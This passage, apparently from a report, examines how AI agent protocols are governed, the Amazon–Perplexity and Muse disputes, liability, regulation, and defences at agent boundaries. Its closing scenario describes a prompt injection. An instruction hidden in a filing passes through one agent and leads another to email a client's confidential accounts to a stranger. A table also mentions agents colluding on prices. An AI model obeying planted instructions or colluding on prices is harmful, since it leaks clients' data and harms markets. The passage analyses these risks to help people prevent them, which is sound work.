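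Only the two leads can propose a change to MCP's governance, and six of the eight have to vote for it. But the leads also appoint and remove the other six, so they could in principle replace anyone who planned to vote no. LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company, is the main outside check, because it must approve any change to the governance.

Agent2Agent (A2A) gives votes to companies instead. In March 2026, before the move, its steering committee had one seat each for Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon's cloud division, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Four members made a quorum and a majority of those present decided most matters, so three companies could pass a change if only four attended. An online vote without a meeting required five of the eight. The charter also let the committee decide who would fill its seats after the first 18 months, which end in December 2026.

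The foundation writes that A2A's broad support depends on "governance that no single participant controls". A2A's charter met that standard better than MCP's does. But all eight votes belonged to companies that sell technology, so the businesses and people who only use agents had no vote.

The maintainers' power depends on voluntary compliance. They can't expel an agent or fine its owner, and MCP's licence lets anyone copy the specification and change it. But a company that changes it may lose its connection to everyone who stays with the original, so a small group can shape the whole network without legal authority over it.

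Neither protocol settles who is legally responsible for an agent, and official work on agent identity is at an early stage. NIST, the US standards agency, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and asked for comments on a paper about agent identity and authorisation. Its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Reid and colleagues warn that identity systems from different vendors may not work together, and that no institution has clearly taken on connecting them.

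### Amazon's power to refuse an agent

A protocol lets two agents communicate, but it doesn't require the owner of a site or app to take part. Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses A2A to pass tasks to agents inside other companies' apps, and Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to accept requests this way. Amazon has refused to take part, and its dispute with the AI company Perplexity directly tests whether a site owner can keep out an agent that a customer has chosen.

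Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions. The user's own browser then communicates with Amazon. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string, a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

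In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of intruding covertly and told it to stop immediately. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop its Comet browser's agent from buying on Amazon while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

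The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took this to mean a person. They considered the assistant a tool, "however advanced". Only the user's browser communicated with Amazon, so in their view the user accessed the store, with the assistant's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals just for using an AI browser. The case went back to the district court (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The appeals court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

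The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and their reasoning depends on how Comet connects to Amazon. A court could decide differently about an agent that contacts a site from its developer's servers. The orchestrator behind the financial report is closer to that kind of agent, because it contacts other companies' servers without going through a person's browser.

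The judges also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's site, shows how much such terms can matter. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the hacking law, but the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

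Amazon now relies on contract law too. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

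Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon says Muse is like a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

A shop can reasonably want to know when it is dealing with an agent, but Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised pages, and it has its own shopping assistant. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the dispute as part of a fight over who controls the customer relationship. Once an agent identifies itself, a site owner can block a competitor's agent as easily as a fraudster's. Honest agents will therefore have a reason to hide their identity unless somebody limits the grounds on which a site can refuse them.

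Amazon's conditions bind customers who accept them, and the company doesn't need a court order to block an agent it can recognise. The Ninth Circuit decided only that Perplexity had probably not broken the hacking laws, and did not require Amazon to let any agent in.

### Who pays when several agents cause harm

Nobody can sue an agent, so a claim has to be against a person or company. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms, so a company whose agent agrees to a bad price will often have to pay it.

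When agents with different owners cause harm together, it can be hard to show which owner was at fault. Courts may apply joint and several liability, which lets the injured party claim the full amount from any one of those responsible. Suppose a faulty financial report costs a client $100,000, and a court assigns 50% of the fault to the search company, 30% to the foreign cloud company and 20% to the investment firm. Under this rule, the client can collect all $100,000 from the investment firm, which then has to recover $80,000 from the other two. Without the rule, the client can collect only $20,000 from the firm and must pursue the others separately. American states differ on which rule they use.

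The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies joint and several liability to defective products, including software. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't cover the client's purely financial loss. It also exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, which leaves most disputes between businesses to contracts and national law.

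### Precautions at the boundary

Companies can prevent some of these disputes. Reid and colleagues group the precautions by who can take them. Their framework is voluntary, though a contract could make any part of it binding.

| Problem | What an agent's owner can do alone | What owners can agree on | What shared infrastructure can provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An agent makes an unauthorised deal** | Require human approval for large or irreversible deals | Common definitions of terms such as "authorise payment" | Both agents confirm the terms, and a cooling-off period follows |
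| **Malicious instructions spread between agents** | Filter and paraphrase incoming text, and limit the agent's permissions | Joint tests with a deliberately compromised agent | Monitored channels, and tags that record where data came from |
| **Confidential data reaches the wrong company** | Keep each counterparty's information separate | A map of data flows and a joint plan for leaks | – |
| **Agents push up prices together** | Monitor the agents' messages and reasoning | A duty to monitor and share the results | Monitoring of the whole market, with automatic pauses |
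| **Owners disagree about what happened** | Sign a record of its own agents' actions | Named arbitrators and rules of evidence | Verified identities and a log that reveals tampering |

An owner can also let its agent work with placeholders instead of a customer's real details. Separate software then fills in only the details each recipient is allowed to see. Because the agent never has the real details, it can't leak them.

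An owner that deals with known partners depends on those partners, or on a platform, for what is in the last two columns. On the open internet, the owner can usually count only on what is in the first column.

Owners have less reason to prevent price collusion than any other problem, because they profit from it. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that began to use pricing algorithms. Margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors, although the algorithms had no way to communicate explicitly. Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared agreement to make monitoring compulsory, but they don't recommend what governments should require where no such agreement exists.

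### What governments can enforce

The EU's AI Act binds anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the supplier is based. Since August 2025, suppliers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Suppliers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a supplier up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a supplier to restrict or withdraw a model.

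Open models are exempt from the first two duties if the supplier publishes the weights and the licence lets anyone use, modify and share them. The exemption doesn't apply to a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Suppliers of models with systemic risk must also test for serious risks and reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

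The number of training calculations is roughly:

6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Training a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token on 30 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^24 calculations, which is below the threshold. Later training that adds relatively few calculations could still make the model very good at hacking. The Commission can declare that such a model poses systemic risk, but it has to notice the danger first, and an order to withdraw an open model wouldn't remove copies people had already downloaded.

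The Act has no separate rules for agents. It treats them as AI systems, and the duties that apply depend mostly on what the system does. It doesn't set out how one company's agent should deal with another's.

In the United States, the main binding federal controls on advanced AI are export rules. The Commerce Department used them against two Anthropic models in June, and it now applies them to advanced chips that Chinese companies use remotely. These rules give the government much less power over open models, because they generally exclude published technology and software. The federal scheme for examining models before release is voluntary.

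The Republican chairs of two House committees want further measures against Chinese open models. The Record describes their report of 20 November 2026 in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies that use such models, and warn that replacing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

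These are only proposals. Such a ban could protect government systems from a hidden flaw in a Chinese model. But American companies outside the banned areas could keep using the model, so the effect on ordinary agent networks would probably be small.

Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The nonprofits want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

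The suit restricts nobody unless a judge grants an order. California's unfair competition law generally requires private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm they fear is in the future. Even a complete victory would bind only the five American developers, not Z.ai or Moonshot.

China's binding rules focus on services for its own public. Under measures from 2023, a company whose generative AI could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. It must also remove illegal content and report it to the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. An agent that generates content for the Chinese public falls under these rules, whether its model is open or closed.

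The 2023 measures don't cover research and development that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, and they don't separately regulate publishing weights for use abroad. China's economic planning agency announced in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The standards are still only planned, but they could eventually apply to releasing weights.

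### What the US and China have agreed

No international body can issue binding orders to AI companies or their agents. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could let officials warn each other quickly, but only after one government had learned of an incident and chosen to share what it knew.

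Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The governments haven't described the guardrails, so nobody can comply with them yet, and they are at most a proposal.

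### A leak between Chicago and Shenzhen

Suppose an investment firm in Chicago needs help with company filings. Its agent, which runs on a hosted American model, finds a document-reading agent in a public directory. A small software firm in Shenzhen runs that second agent on a downloaded model. The two firms have no contract, and their agents communicate through the A2A protocol.

A stranger has hidden an instruction in one of the filings. The Shenzhen agent copies it into its summary, and the Chicago agent follows it and emails a client's unpublished accounts to the stranger. The client loses $200,000 when a competitor uses the accounts. Such attempts are common. Reid and colleagues cite researchers who found 506 hidden or open instructions to other agents on Moltbook in 72 hours.

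| Party | What it could see | What it could stop | What it might pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chicago firm** | Its own agent's messages and emails | The email, if it checks before sending | Damages to its client |
| **Shenzhen firm** | The filing and its own agent's summary | The summary, before it leaves | Damages, if the Chicago firm can prove fault and enforce a judgment |
| **Owner of the hosted model** | Text going into and out of the model | Further requests from the Chicago firm | Little, if its terms limit its liability |
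| **Developer of the downloaded model** | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| **A2A's maintainers** | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| **US and Chinese authorities** | Nothing until someone reports the leak | Companies in their own country, probably too late | Nothing, though a court could order either firm to pay |

The Chicago firm has the best chance of preventing the leak. It could require a person to approve any email that contains client files, or block the agent's access to email while it works with strangers. The hosted model's owner might also detect the instruction, but it would have to act within seconds and might not know which files were confidential. Cancelling the A2A task would not help once the agent had emailed the accounts.

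Investigators would then need logs from both countries. The Chicago firm can show that the instruction came from Shenzhen, but it can't inspect the other agent or force its owner to reveal the original filing. American officials could ask China for help. A $200,000 loss is probably too small for the incident channel unless many other firms have suffered the same attack.

The client can sue the Chicago firm at home, and would have a good case if their contract required the firm to protect the accounts. The firm would find it much harder to recover that money from Shenzhen. If a lawsuit cost $90,000 and had a 30% chance of recovering the full $200,000, it would recover $60,000 on average, so the firm would be better off accepting the loss. An agreement to arbitrate disputes would help, because the US and China both belong to the New York Convention, under which courts in more than 170 countries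 enforce foreign arbitration awards. If arbitration cost $50,000 and had a 60% chance of success, it would recover $120,000 on average. But the firms would have had to agree to it before their agents exchanged any documents.

A central marketplace host could have seen both sides of the exchange, scanned the summary for hidden instructions and compensated the client from a deposit. Covering this loss would require a deposit of at least $200,000, which is a lot for a small software firm to set aside for a job that may pay a few dollars.
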